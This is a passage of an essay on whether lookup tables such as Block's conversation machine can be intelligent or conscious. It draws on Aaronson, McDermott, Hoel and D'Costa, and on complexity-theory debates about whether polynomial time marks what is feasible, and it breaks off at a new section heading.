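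The difference is slight for a number as small as 1591, because anyone who tries the primes in order reaches the factor 37 on the twelfth attempt. It is much greater for large numbers. John D. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, reports that Eric Lu factored RSA-260, a 260-digit product of two large primes that was set as a public challenge. If each prime has 130 digits, a person could multiply them on paper with 16,900 single-digit products and many additions.

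The same approach helps with knowledge that people can't put into words. A four-year-old can't say that addition is commutative (that the order of the numbers makes no difference), but she won't expect a stack of books to get taller when someone shuffles it. Aaronson suggests that she has a method for confirming any particular case of x + y = y + x but can't yet handle the general statement.

He finds a similar distinction in what mathematicians call a "known" prime. The largest one in 2011 was 2^43,112,609 − 1, and a volunteer project, the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, later found 2^136,279,841 − 1, which has 41,024,320 digits (GIMPS, 2024). Nobody would say that "the first prime larger than 2^136,279,841 − 1" is a known prime, even though a simple program would eventually find it. The program is certain to succeed because there is always a prime between a number and its double.

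Aaronson suggests that the difference between a known prime 2ᵏ − 1 and the next prime after it lies in the methods available for finding them. One method takes k and prints the digits of 2ᵏ − 1 in a time that grows polynomially with the number of digits. He knew of no comparably fast method that provably finds the next prime. Being able to print the digits can't explain the difference, because mathematicians would happily call 2ᵏ − 1 a known prime if they had a proof that it was prime, even if no computer could store its digits.

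The obstacle was that nobody had proved a good limit on how far away the next prime can be. Even the Riemann hypothesis implies only that the gap after an n-bit prime is at most about n × 2^(n/2), which is still exponential. According to Cramér's conjecture, the gap is never more than about n². Aaronson notes that if someone proved this, "the first prime larger than 2ᵏ − 1" would count as known by his criterion. It is slightly odd that the prime would count as known before anyone had computed any of its digits.

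### Objections to the family criterion

Someone who can compute two functions quickly can also add their results or feed the output of one into the other, and can keep combining functions this way indefinitely. Aaronson argues that this does not bring back omniscience, because with the right starting rules, which Cobham supplied, the combinations never go beyond polynomial time. If no fast factoring method exists, a person could know how to do everything the rules allow and still not know how to factor large numbers.

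But in this model she already knows every polynomial-time method, so it is hard to see how she could learn a new one. Aaronson answers that she might have an ability without realising it, or know a method without knowing what it is good for. He admits that a full theory would then have to explain how people know things about methods, and he doesn't claim to have one.

Another difficulty is that every question belongs to many families. Whether 432,150 is composite (has factors other than itself and 1) is hard for people to answer as a question about large numbers in general, but trivial as a question about numbers ending in 0. Aaronson concludes that a person knows the answer to a question if she recognises that it belongs to some family for which she has a fast method. Similarly, anyone who notices that 1591 is 40² − 3² can factor it into 37 × 43 as easily as she can check the product.

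The criterion is clearer than the word "solve" because applying it doesn't depend on what anyone already thinks of lookup tables. It requires a method that is reliable, covers the whole family, and works in reasonable time. The table below shows how these requirements apply to families with no limit on input length.

| System | Always right | Handles inputs of any length | Quick | Verdict of Šekrst and Skansi |
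|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random adder | no | no | yes | does not compute |
| Table of three-digit products | yes | no | yes | computes without solving |
| School multiplication | yes | yes | yes | solves |
| Testing every possible guest list | yes | yes | no | a solution, but a poor one |
| Conversation table | yes | no | yes | computes without solving |

Both lookup tables fail because they stop at a certain length, not because they are slow. This is close to Levesque's reason for saying that Book A's reader isn't adding. If the family includes only conversations of up to an hour, the conversation table meets all three requirements and would count as knowing how to converse under Aaronson's criterion. Excluding it requires either a limit on program size or a family of conversations with no maximum length.

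A judge also cannot establish from answers alone that a system has a method for an unlimited family of questions. Maguire, Moser and Maguire give a short proof in *A clarification on Turing's test and its implications for machine intelligence*. Suppose an observer asks a sealed box finitely many yes-or-no questions and concludes that it computes a certain function. A second box could give the same answers to those questions but the wrong answer to one she didn't ask. She would reach the same conclusion about the second box and be mistaken.

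Maguire and colleagues compare this to an exam. A student might happen to have memorized the answers to exactly the questions asked. No exam can rule this out completely, but a good one can make it very unlikely by keeping the questions secret and drawing them from many parts of the subject, so that the only easy way to pass is to master it. So although the proof rules out certainty, a judge can still have strong evidence, and Shieber's argument about limited storage provides it.

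### Whether a waterfall computes chess moves

The family criterion takes for granted that we can tell which method a system is carrying out. Searle and the philosopher Hilary Putnam have each given an argument that threatens this assumption. It is supposed to show that a computation has meaning only relative to an observer, and therefore that thinking can't be a kind of computation. In Aaronson's version it concerns a waterfall, and runs as follows:

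1. The laws of physics take each possible initial state of the waterfall to a different final state.
2. An observer can label these states however she likes, for example by labelling each initial state with a chess position and the resulting final state with a good move in that position.
3. Under these labels, the waterfall computes good chess moves.
4. Under other labels it computes something else, so what it computes depends on the observer.

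David Chalmers parodied this kind of reasoning by arguing that a cake recipe, being only symbols, can never produce anything crumbly. Aaronson instead asks how a player would use a waterfall to play chess. She would have to translate the position on the board into an initial state, let the water fall, and translate the final state back into a move. But to label the final states with good moves, she must already have found a good move for every position. Her labels would form a lookup table for chess, which she could use without the waterfall.

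Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, another program plays equally well with similar time and memory and never consults it. If he is right, the translation computes the moves and the waterfall contributes nothing. The comparison should count program size too, because a translator with the whole list of labels built in could be quick and use little working memory.

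Complexity theorists face the same difficulty when they ask which problems in P are the hardest. If a reduction may take polynomial time, then every problem in P reduces to every other, because the program doing the translation can solve the problem itself. They therefore restrict the translating program, typically to a working memory of about log n bits for an input of length n. For a million-bit input, that is about 20 bits or a small multiple of that, enough to keep track of a few positions in the input but not to store a copy of it. Aaronson concludes that calling two computations equivalent is meaningless unless the translation between them is too weak to solve either problem alone.

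A defender of the waterfall argument can object that this assumes a "reasonable" way of writing down the waterfall's states, and ask who decides what is reasonable. Aaronson accepts that some choice is necessary. Factoring would be trivial if people wrote every whole number as a list of its prime factors, but nobody concludes from this that factoring is easy. He argues that a description of the waterfall that already contained the solutions to chess problems would no longer be just a description of a waterfall. He calls his test "perfectly observer-independent", which is slightly overstated because the test depends on a standard way of describing physical states. But that standard doesn't have to mention chess, so an observer can't make the waterfall play chess just by relabelling its states.

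Aaronson's test answers the claim that everything computes everything, but not Searle's other claim, that even a real chess program manipulates symbols without understanding them. By this test, the conversation table does compute its side of the conversation, as Šekrst and Skansi say. The judge types ordinary sentences and the table returns ordinary sentences, so there is almost nothing to translate, and without the table there would be no replies. But the table has no method that would keep working in a longer conversation.

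## Whether a thought experiment may ignore resource limits

Many philosophers would say that the size of the conversation table doesn't matter to the argument. A definition of intelligence applies to every possible system, including systems too large for this universe. If the table could give sensible replies without being intelligent, then giving sensible replies isn't the same as being intelligent, and nobody has to build the table to show that.

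### Why a counterexample can be too big to build

The same reasoning works in mathematics. Suppose someone defines a prime as any whole number above 1 that has no factor between 2 and 10^(10^200), other than itself. This gives the right answer for every number anyone could ever write out in digits. It is still a bad definition, because the product of two primes above the limit satisfies it and isn't prime. That product has more than 10²⁰⁰ digits, too many to fit even in Shieber's universe-sized store, but nobody would defend the definition for that reason.

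Philosophers distinguish two kinds of possibility. Something is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it, and logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. A spaceship that outruns light is logically possible but, as far as anyone knows, physically impossible. A round square is impossible in both senses. The conversation table seems to belong with the spaceship, since a very long list involves no contradiction.

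Block relies on this distinction when he considers the complaint that his machine is too big. He starts from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for a test of 100 sentences. He accepts that this exceeds the number of particles in the universe, but says his argument needs only logical possibility. Behaviourists generally offered their definitions as analyses of concepts, and he can't see what experiment would support this one as an empirical hypothesis.

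He adds that the machine may be physically possible after all, because nothing in the physics of 1981 ruled out a region of infinitely divisible matter. Such a region might even contain creatures the size of electrons who would do the recording. Shieber's holographic limit is an objection to this only if the proposal is about our universe.

Block also considers a behaviourist who claims only that the definition is a law of human psychology, not a truth about the concept. How much information fits into a given space depends on physics, for example on whether matter divides without limit. Block points out that physics could change while psychology stayed the same. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, people might still think as they do now. There could therefore be a world with our psychological laws and enough room for the table, and the supposed law would be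 false there.

One might object that a world with unlimited storage has different laws of thought, because brute force works much better there. Block replies that this begs the question, because if the lookup table can't think in any world, extra storage only makes thought easier to simulate. His reply relies on the premise that the table doesn't think, so it may not persuade readers who doubt that premise.

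An imaginary table can refute a definition of intelligence only if it satisfies that definition. Daniel Dennett, responding to an early version of Block's paper in 1978, suggested adding the condition that an intelligent system must produce its sensible replies in a way that avoids an exponential explosion of search. The table fails this condition in every possible world, so it is not a counterexample to the amended definition. Block answers that anyone who adds the condition has accepted his main point, because the condition restricts what happens inside the system.

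Block also thinks that other unintelligent machines would meet the condition. One example is a computer that predicts everything you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It can simulate a second hour by solving the same equations again on the same equipment, so the resources it needs don't have to grow exponentially. Block thinks it would be computing trajectories and not doing philosophy. He admits that he hasn't fully argued for this, and anyone who thinks an accurate brain simulation would be intelligent will disagree. But he is right about the concession, because the principle that size doesn't matter lets the table count as a counterexample to pure behaviourism but is no objection to a definition that already limits resources.

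### Turning an intelligent program into a table

A thought experiment also depends on judging the imagined case correctly, and McDermott thinks that most people misjudge this one. Philosophers who allow themselves unlimited storage and time have to accept everything else those resources make possible. For example, the same resources would let someone turn an intelligent program into the conversation table through a series of mechanical steps that change no replies.

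He asks his opponents to grant that some program could model a person's thinking well enough to converse for an hour, leaving aside whether it would have experiences. He thinks anyone who refuses has already decided that machines can't be intelligent, so the table adds nothing to their case.

The steps resemble ones programmers use to make software faster. In loop unrolling, for example, a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) replaces "do this three times" with three copies of the instruction. The program becomes longer, but it no longer has to check after each round whether to continue.

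A very small program can show the method. On each of two turns, the judge types 1 or 2, and the program replies with the total so far.

| Stage | The program |
|---|---|
| Original | Set the total to 0. Do this twice: read a number, add it to the total, print the total. |
| Unroll the loop | Set the total to 0. Read a number, add it, print the total. |
| Make a branch for each first number | Set the total to 0 and read a number. If it is 1, add 1 and print the total, then read a number, add it and print the total. If it is 2, add 2 and print the total, then read a number, add it and print the total. |
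| Work out the first reply in advance | Read a number. If it is 1, print 1, then read a number, add it to 1 and print the result. If it is 2, print 2, then read a number, add it to 2 and print the result. |
| Do the same for the second number | After 1, print 1. After 2, print 2. After 1 and 1, print 2. After 1 and 2, print 3. After 2 and 1, print 3. After 2 and 2, print 4. |

The last row is a lookup table with six entries. It doesn't add or keep a total, but it gives the judge exactly the same replies. Extending the test to twenty turns only requires changing "twice" to "twenty times" in the original program, but the table would need 2,097,150 entries.

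McDermott does the same to a model of Aunt Bertha. On each pass through its loop, the model reads a remark, computes a reply from its knowledge base (its store of beliefs), and updates the knowledge base. McDermott first adds a countdown so that the loop must end within the hour. He then splits the program into about 10³⁶⁷ branches, one for each possible opening remark. Within a branch, the remark and the knowledge base are both fixed, so the compiler can compute the reply beforehand and keep only the text and its timing. If the model needs random numbers, the compiler draws them in advance.

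Repeating this for every later remark produces an enormous list of rules of the form "if the judge has typed this, print that". McDermott proves that the list has the same structure as Block's table. The process eliminates the knowledge base, which might originally have contained the fact that Aunt Bertha's husband is Herb. The final list just stores "Herb" as the reply wherever the judge asks for her husband's name.

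McDermott then asks at what point the program stopped being intelligent. Its abilities never changed, and he sees no plausible step at which it could have lost its mental states. He concludes that if the model was intelligent, nobody can dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent too, though with a lifespan of one hour.

A mailing-list message, *RE: Implementation*, makes a similar argument about consciousness using a real technique for speeding up simulations of cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change according to the same local rule. Programmers sometimes store what happens to particular patterns of cells, so that the computer can skip many steps when a pattern recurs. A small store of patterns seems harmless, even if the automaton is running a conscious program. But programmers could keep enlarging the store until the simulation was almost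 entirely a huge lookup table.

### Tables written by actors

McDermott needs the table's entries to be generated in this mechanical way because he rejects the usual story, in which people write them. He argues that a table written by people only passes on their thoughts after a delay.

McDermott starts with an actor who sits at the keyboard during the test and pretends to be Aunt Bertha, which is cheating. Next, he imagines 10³⁶⁷ actors who each record a reply to one possible opening remark. When the judge types, a machine plays back the recording that fits, and the actors start recording replies to the next remark. The judge is still talking to actors. McDermott then lets them work two remarks ahead, then three, until they have recorded the whole tree before the test begins. He finds no point, not even a fuzzy one, at which the delay becomes so long that the replies stop being the actors'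 own. He therefore bars any table written this way from taking the test.

Block compares his machine to a two-way radio but notes an important difference. The person at the other end of a radio has to hear each question, whereas no signal from the judge reaches the people who wrote the table, so it could keep replying after they had all died. Block concludes that the machine itself has the capacity to reply, though the intelligence it shows is still its programmers'.

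Block had mentioned another way of constructing the table, although McDermott says that nobody has ever proposed one. The programmers could work out Aunt Bertha's replies from a psychological or physiological theory of her, which Block says would make no essential difference. In a footnote he adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by cosmic accident, with no intelligent authors to echo. On this account, the machine is unintelligent because its information processing is "of the most elementary sort". Banning human authors therefore doesn't remove Block's reason for denying that the table is intelligent.

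### Whether the table still thinks

The philosopher Robert Kirk, whom McDermott quotes, says that Block's program doesn't work out its own responses because "that was done in advance" by the people who prepared the dialogues. The same objection applies to McDermott's table. To replace Aunt Bertha's way of reacting to a remark with a fixed string, the compiler has to carry out the steps the model would have taken to react. McDermott calls the transformations "perfectly mindless", which is true of the rules for rewriting code, but following those rules includes running the model's own code, or something equivalent, for every possible conversation. If running that code counts as thinking, the compiler does an immense amount of thinking, and the table records the results.

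This is a problem for McDermott's rule about actors. If an actor's recorded thoughts remain the actor's, it is hard to see why the model's recorded thoughts should belong to the table. He could answer that the table is the model in another form, whereas no table is an actor in another form. But that answer assumes the table is still the same thinker, which his opponents dispute.

Others object that the table lacks the right intermediate states. The original adding program has a running total, which the final list lacks. Similarly, someone who hears bad news early in a conversation becomes sad, and her sadness affects many later replies, but in the table the bad news only determines which branch comes next. McDermott quotes the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, who say that the table's earlier states play "the wrong kind of role" in causing its later ones.

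McDermott replies that the difference is one of detail, and that a diagram of the tree doesn't show how a machine gets from one position to the next. Distinguishing 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ positions takes only about 58,000 bits, or seven kilobytes (McDermott says about 50,000 bits). A full working model of Aunt Bertha could move the machine between those positions, and the machine's behaviour would still fit the tree. This defends the tree well as a description of behaviour, but it doesn't defend the stored table, which is a particular mechanism that only finds the matching entry.

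A change can be real without having a sharp boundary, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. In the adding example, the loss can be measured. The original program performs two additions during the conversation, the version with the first reply worked out in advance performs one, and the final list performs none. If intelligence depends on work done during the conversation, it could disappear over the same steps.

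McDermott anticipates a version of this objection, in which real thoughts are gradually replaced by mere dispositions to type certain things. Critics of behaviourism had argued that nobody could translate a belief into a list of dispositions, because the list would never end or would keep mentioning other beliefs. McDermott replies that an hour's conversation can go only finitely many ways, so the list does end. "She believes her husband is Herb" becomes a very long statement of what she would type in each possible conversation. So a complete list exists, but having the belief might still consist in something else that explains the list.

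McDermott's argument makes it harder to treat the table's lack of intelligence as obvious. Someone who still denies that the table is intelligent probably has to say that thinking must happen during the conversation or requires certain kinds of internal state. Both views are reasonable, but neither depends on the table's size, and both imply that the list with six entries is not intelligent either.

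### Hoel's argument about language models

The table has recently come up in a dispute about consciousness, where it matters a great deal whether anyone could build it. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, the neuroscientist Hoel (2026) argues that today's language models cannot qualify as conscious under any testable and informative theory of consciousness.

Hoel treats a test of such a theory as a comparison. The theory uses data about a system's internal workings, such as a brain scan, to predict what the system is experiencing. The experimenter separately infers the experience from what the system says and does. If the predictions and inferences disagree in every case, the theory is false.

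Suppose someone swaps the system for another with the same outputs but different internal workings. Julian D'Costa (2026), in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, illustrates this with two chips that multiply single digits. One reads the product from a 100-cell memory, and the other works it out by shifting and adding. Both print 56 for 7 × 8. A theory that bases its predictions on how information flows inside a system will treat the two chips differently, even though an experimenter who goes by their answers must treat them alike. The theory is therefore wrong about at least one of them, and Hoel thinks we can know this without running an experiment.

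A theory can avoid the mismatch if its predictions depend only on outputs. But the experimenter's inferences depend on the same data, so the two could never disagree, and no experiment could provide evidence against the theory. Hoel calls such theories trivial. One example is the view that being conscious is nothing more than acting conscious.

Hoel applies this to language models by considering three systems with the same outputs: the language model, a neural network with a single layer of units between input and output, and a lookup table. He argues that only a trivial theory could count the table as conscious, because it never changes and no information flows between its parts. An informative theory that counts the language model as conscious must rely on some feature that the table lacks, such as many layers. But all three systems have the same outputs, so the experimenter draws the same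 inferences about each, and the theory must be wrong about one of them. Hoel explains in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Proving (literally) that ChatGPT isn't conscious* that anyone who takes a language model's claim to be conscious seriously should take the same claim from either substitute just as seriously.

To conclude that language models are not conscious, Hoel also needs the premise that some informative theory of consciousness is true. In *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, the blogger jacktlab objects that this premise excludes illusionism, the view that consciousness as people usually conceive of it doesn't exist. jacktlab compares Hoel to a ghost researcher who rejects the idea that there are no ghosts on the grounds that it would leave no informative theory of ghosts. A commenter who appears to be Hoel replies that if consciousness is an illusion, language models don't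 have it either.

Hoel thinks his argument may not apply to people because they learn continually. A person who hears the same question twice may answer differently the second time, whereas a deployed language model has fixed parameters and must be given the whole conversation again with each new message. A lookup table could take the whole history as its input, but Hoel says it would then be computing a different function from the person, so it would not be a fair substitute. His objection is open to doubt, because Block's table takes the whole conversation as its input, and a judge who saw only typed replies couldn't tell it from a person who was learning.

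His conclusion is only about consciousness. In The Intrinsic Perspective he says that language models are intelligent "at least by any colloquial meaning of the word".

### A table of 10⁹⁶⁴¹ bytes

Hoel describes substitutes for language models as "well-defined and constructible". D'Costa tests this by calculating the size of a lookup table that would replace Pythia-12B, an openly available model with 12 billion parameters that takes up about 40 gigabytes. The model reads at most 2,048 tokens at a time, from a vocabulary of 50,688, so there are 50,688²⁰⁴⁸ possible inputs of full length, or about 4.4 × 10⁹⁶³⁵. For each input, the model scores how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. At 8 bytes per score, each entry in the table takes 405,504 bytes, and the whole table takes 1.8 × 10⁹⁶⁴¹ bytes, the figure D'Costa gives.

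Storing only the most likely next token, in two bytes, would barely help, because the table would still need 8.8 × 10⁹⁶³⁵ bytes. D'Costa estimates that data centres covering every planet in the galaxy would fall short of the full table by a factor of 10⁹⁵⁹⁹. Shieber's universe-sized store would fall short by a factor of about 10⁹⁴⁵⁸. Even with two-byte entries, that store could cover only inputs of up to 38 tokens, or roughly thirty words.

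D'Costa concludes that Hoel's comparison can't take place. Hoel defines inferences as empirical reasons to think that a system is conscious, so somebody has to observe the system. Nobody can build the table, so nobody can observe it, and a theory's prediction has no inference to contradict. D'Costa adds that when people see a system converse like a language model, they can infer that it has some nontrivial internal structure, because a table that could do the same would not fit in the galaxy.

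This last step is a form of the evidential claim, and the calculation supports it well. But the calculation doesn't support the claim in the post's title that any large table someone could really implement must be conscious, because a system can have a complicated structure without having experiences.

### Whether falsification should depend on budgets

A reply under D'Costa's post is presumably Hoel's, since its writer speaks as the paper's author. The writer says that the paper never required substitutes to be physically constructible, and that such a requirement would severely handicap science. If someone could mathematically define a machine that would falsify general relativity but would be too big to build, physicists should start looking for another theory rather than take comfort in the fact that no one can build it.

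The paper is less clear about this than the reply. It says the steps from language model to table are "literally constructible via known methods", and gives this as a reason the argument applies more forcefully to language models than to people. Perhaps "constructible" means only that a known procedure would produce the table if resources were unlimited. But then, as D'Costa points out, we might as well consider equally unbuildable tables for people.

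The reply is stronger on the main point. The table's definition specifies every output, so we can know what it would print without running it. D'Costa expects this answer but can only insist that the comparison needs real observations.

*Tractable Falsifiability* (2015) proposes including resource limits in falsification by requiring that when an observation is inconsistent with a theory, there is also a short proof of the inconsistency. It gives examples of economic theories that are falsifiable in the usual sense but fail this stricter test. So limiting resources is more workable than the reply implies. However, the proposal limits the length of a proof, not the resources an apparatus requires, and the proof that the table matches the language model takes only one line.

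D'Costa's calculation is more useful against Hoel's assumption that the inference stays the same when the table replaces the model. When a listener hears a report of pain, she infers that the speaker is in pain partly because of her beliefs about what kinds of thing can talk. In this universe, those beliefs exclude giant tables. If such tables were common, or if she knew she was talking to one, the same words would be much weaker evidence. Hoel could answer that he bases inferences on outputs alone to keep them neutral between theories. But people normally use more evidence than that, and conflict with an inference based on so little is a weaker reason to reject a theory.

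Hoel also suggests that current technology might be able to turn a small enough language model into a table. That seems right, since the table for a model that read at most four characters from an alphabet of 100 would need only 100 million entries for full-length inputs. But nobody would treat the model's replies to such short messages as evidence of consciousness, so those replies could hardly falsify a theory on which the table is not conscious.

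The reply's other point is that the table is only one of several substitutes. Another is the network with a single layer between input and output. A theorem guarantees that a wide enough network of this kind can approximate the model as closely as anyone likes, but not that the network will be small enough to build. The version Hoel describes for copying a table has one unit for each possible input, so it can't be built either.

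The other substitute, the shortest program with the same outputs, is a better choice for Hoel. Pythia is a program with those outputs, so the shortest one can't be longer than Pythia and would fit on a laptop, though it might run extremely slowly. D'Costa's calculation therefore doesn't affect it. But a very short program isn't obviously unconscious in the way that a table seems to be. Under some theory, both it and the language model might count as conscious because their workings share the relevant features. Hoel says that a theory which always classifies the two programs alike must depend only on their outputs, but such a theory might still classify the table differently. Hoel therefore still needs the table, which nobody can build.

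### Which claim the objection touches

The objection that size is an engineering matter affects only the constitutive claim. The practical and evidential claims are about real machines, so an imaginary table can't refute them.

The constitutive claim, that efficiency is part of intelligence, has to hold for every possible system, so one intelligent but wasteful system would refute it. Block's table doesn't refute it, because anyone who accepts the claim would expect such a wasteful machine to be unintelligent. If McDermott is right, the table he derives from Aunt Bertha is a counterexample. Even if he is wrong, the compact program that counts to 2ⁿ before each reply is a strong candidate, since it works out every reply during the conversation.

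## Whether polynomial time is the right place to draw the line

A standard based on polynomial growth can give odd results in individual cases. A program that counts to 2ⁿ before its nth reply fails it, while a simulated brain that runs a million times too slowly passes. Complexity theorists know about such cases but still draw the line at polynomial time because it works well across whole classes of machines and problems.

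### Changing the machine and combining the parts

If the definition of a feasible task depended on the type of computer, we would learn little about the task from it. Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, give the example of recognising palindromes, words that read the same backwards. For a word of length n, a Turing machine with several tapes needs about n steps, but a machine with a single tape needs about n². If "feasible" meant taking about n steps, the task would be feasible only on the first machine. If it means taking polynomial time, the task is feasible on both.

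Feasible tasks should also combine into feasible tasks. Suppose the limit were n² steps. One program could turn an input of length n into an output of length n², and a second program could then take n⁴ steps on that output, the square of its length. Each program stays within the limit, but the combination exceeds it. This can't happen with polynomial time, because a polynomial of a polynomial is still a polynomial. Ladha and colleagues add that polynomial time is the smallest class that contains everything computable in n² steps and whose programs can be combined in these ways without leaving the class. Anyone who accepts n² and wants feasible tasks to combine in these ways has to accept the higher powers too, including n¹⁰⁰⁰.

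Ladha and colleagues don't think the high powers matter much. Some problems provably need them, but mathematicians constructed those problems for that purpose. With problems people care about, the power usually falls after someone finds a polynomial-time method. The first such method for factoring polynomials, published in 1982, took about n⁸ steps, and current methods take about n³. They call this pattern "a social phenomenon", not a theorem. They suggest that escaping brute-force search takes a new idea about the problem, and that refining the idea afterwards is easier. That is plausible, but researchers may also lose interest in problems whose methods stay slow, which would make the pattern look stronger than it is.

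### Cobham's axioms

In 1965 Alan Cobham described the same class of functions without mentioning machines or running times. He started with some functions that are plainly easy to compute and some rules for building new functions from old ones, and asked what the rules could produce. Aaronson gives a version that goes roughly like this:

1. Some functions are easy from the start, such as adding, multiplying, counting the binary digits of a number, and reading or changing one digit.
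2. If two functions are easy, then computing both is easy, and so is feeding the output of one into the other.
3. An easy function called "smash" turns a number with n binary digits into one with about n² digits.
4. Repeating an easy step is easy, as long as the number of repetitions is no more than the number of digits in something already computed, and the step never makes its input longer.

If the input has 100 digits, smash turns it into a number with about 10,000 digits, which permits 10,000 repetitions. A second smash permits 100 million. Each use raises the power of n, the number of digits in the input, but no fixed number of uses permits 2ⁿ repetitions for every n. Raising one number to the power of another can't be on the list of easy functions, because the result may have exponentially many digits. Cobham's rules produce exactly the functions that a Turing machine can compute in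 polynomial time.

Aaronson concedes that smash and the ban on longer results seem to bring in polynomial time "through the back door". In 1992 Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook defined polynomial time without either. They let a loop use its earlier results as data, but not to decide how many times another loop runs. For example, a program that starts with one letter and doubles the text n times ends up with 2ⁿ letters. Each doubling is itself a loop that copies the text, and its number of rounds depends on the text produced so far, which the rule forbids. Ladha and colleagues connect this with an old worry in the foundations of mathematics about definitions that presuppose what they define.

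People have arrived at polynomial time from very different directions, which is good evidence that it is a natural class. But a class can be mathematically natural without marking the limit of what a person or a computer can do.

### Trying to prove that the line is right

Turing supported his account of computability by analysing what a person does when calculating on paper. Ladha and colleagues repeat the analysis for someone with only a feasible amount of paper and time. They arrive at a Turing machine with a feasible time limit, but the analysis doesn't make "feasible" any more precise or show that the limit has to be polynomial.

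People also use the word differently for different tasks. Specialists in property testing, who judge enormous data sets from small samples, regard even reading the whole input as infeasible. Writing down a Fibonacci number takes exponential time, because adding a digit to the input makes the answer about ten times as long. The millionth Fibonacci number has 208,988 digits, while "1,000,000" has only seven. Yet most people would say that Fibonacci numbers are easy to compute, because each is the sum of the two before it.

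Ladha and colleagues think nobody will find a better argument until complexity theorists solve some of their open problems. One is whether P equals BPP, the class of yes-or-no problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time if it may toss coins and sometimes make a mistake. Most computer scientists expect the two to be equal, but nobody had proved it when Ladha and colleagues wrote in July 2026. They say that an argument precise enough to put the line at P would also have to settle this question.

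This seems too strong. Someone could show that feasible work is P without coins and BPP with them, and still not know whether P equals BPP. But a weaker point holds. People and computers can toss coins, so there is a good case that BPP is the right class, and nobody can insist on P without a proof that the two are equal.

### An exponential method that beats a polynomial one

Aaronson mentions an obvious objection to drawing the line at polynomial time. A method that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps is exponential, but in practice it would be much faster than a polynomial method that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. The two take equally long when n × ln(1.00000001) = 10,000 × ln(n), or n ≈ 10¹² × ln(n), since ln(1.00000001) ≈ 10⁻⁸. The exponential method therefore takes fewer steps for every input size n from 2 to about 3.1 × 10¹³.

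| Input length n | Steps at 1.00000001ⁿ | Steps at n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 1 | 2 × 10³⁰¹⁰ |
| 1 billion | about 22,000 | 10⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| 10 billion | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| 31 trillion | about 10¹³⁴⁹²³ | about 10¹³⁴⁹²³ |
| 100 trillion | about 10⁴³⁴²⁹⁴ | 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ |

A computer that performs a billion steps per second would take about three hours to run the exponential method on an input of three billion symbols, but it could never finish running the polynomial method, even on two symbols. The polynomial method is faster only for inputs of more than 31 trillion symbols, which are too long for either method to be practical.

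Aaronson defends the line by saying that running times like these almost never turn up. He doesn't claim to know why, and he lists the question among those that philosophers might help to answer. Some running times also fall between polynomial and exponential. For example, n to the power log n grows faster than every polynomial but more slowly than 2ⁿ.

### Tests with a time limit

Growth rates describe running time as inputs get longer without limit, but people and tests are finite. Formally, any test with a maximum length takes constant time, because some fixed number of steps, however large, is enough for every input it allows. Cobham's axioms don't avoid this problem. In Aaronson's version, any function that is zero for all but finitely many inputs is assumed to be efficiently computable, and the conversation table computes such a function.

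Aaronson accepts that the Turing Test may not extend meaningfully to unlimited lengths, and he asks about growth only to the extent that it does. This makes his question clear, but the question has no content if the test can't be extended.

Later in the essay he considers the general objection that a statement about growth rates logically implies nothing about inputs of 10,000 symbols. He replies that every scientific theory is an approximation, and that anyone who rejects the conclusions of the best one available should explain why. For example, someone who believes that quantum computers will never be useful should say whether the physics is wrong, whether ordinary computers can do the same work, or whether the overheads are too large. This is a fair defence of complexity theory as a science, but it helps less with defining intelligence by a growth rate, because a definition has to classify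 finite creatures correctly.

For a particular machine, it is better to count actual resources. Shieber compared the number of bits a store can hold with the number a judge can say, and his argument needs no assumption about where the line between feasible and infeasible growth lies. *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories* (2025) distinguishes combinatoric tractability, which concerns how running time grows with the amount of material, from real-time tractability, which concerns whether a system finishes soon enough for the task. The counting program fails the combinatoric standard, though its early replies meet the real-time one. The slow brain meets the combinatoric standard but is too slow for the task. According to the paper, real-time speed is the main question for purely generative systems, because neither their training nor their operation involves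 a combinatorial explosion.

### Typical inputs and quantum computers

Complexity theorists usually classify a method by its worst case, which can be misleading. Linear programming is the task of finding the best plan within a set of limits, such as the most profitable output for a factory with a fixed supply of materials. George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 needs about 2ⁿ steps on some specially constructed problems, but it is fast on most problems in practice, and people have used it for decades. Leonid Khachiyan published the first polynomial-time method around 1980, but it was too slow for practical use, so someone who chose between the two by growth rate alone would have picked the wrong one.

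Aaronson answers that complexity theorists no longer study only the worst case. Cryptographers need problems that are hard on average, since a code is useless if an attacker can break most messages. Discrete logarithms, on which several codes depend, are as hard for random inputs as for the hardest ones. When he wrote, no one knew whether any NP-complete problem has this property. Studying the average also requires knowing how likely each input is. Aaronson admits that it is hard to say what the problems that "normally arise in practice" have in common, and it is especially hard for conversation.

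Quantum computers may change where the line belongs. In the 1990s Peter Shor proved that a quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time, which nobody knows how to do on an ordinary one. BQP is the class of problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. It contains all of P and probably more. If engineers can build large, reliable quantum computers, BQP is a better candidate than P for the class of feasible problems.

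Some prominent researchers, including Gil Kalai and Leonid Levin, doubt that anyone can build large-scale quantum computers. Nor has anyone proved that BQP is larger than P. A proof would also show that some problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory can't be solved in polynomial time, which is also unproven. Aaronson regards the line's sensitivity to quantum physics as a strength. Quantum and ordinary computers can compute the same functions, so computability theory doesn't distinguish between them.

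Moving the line to BQP would change the debate about minds less than one might expect. No known quantum method solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time. Van Rooij (2003) also points out in *Tractable Cognition* that even if quantum computers can be built, they may not be the right model of human thought.

### The tractable cognition thesis

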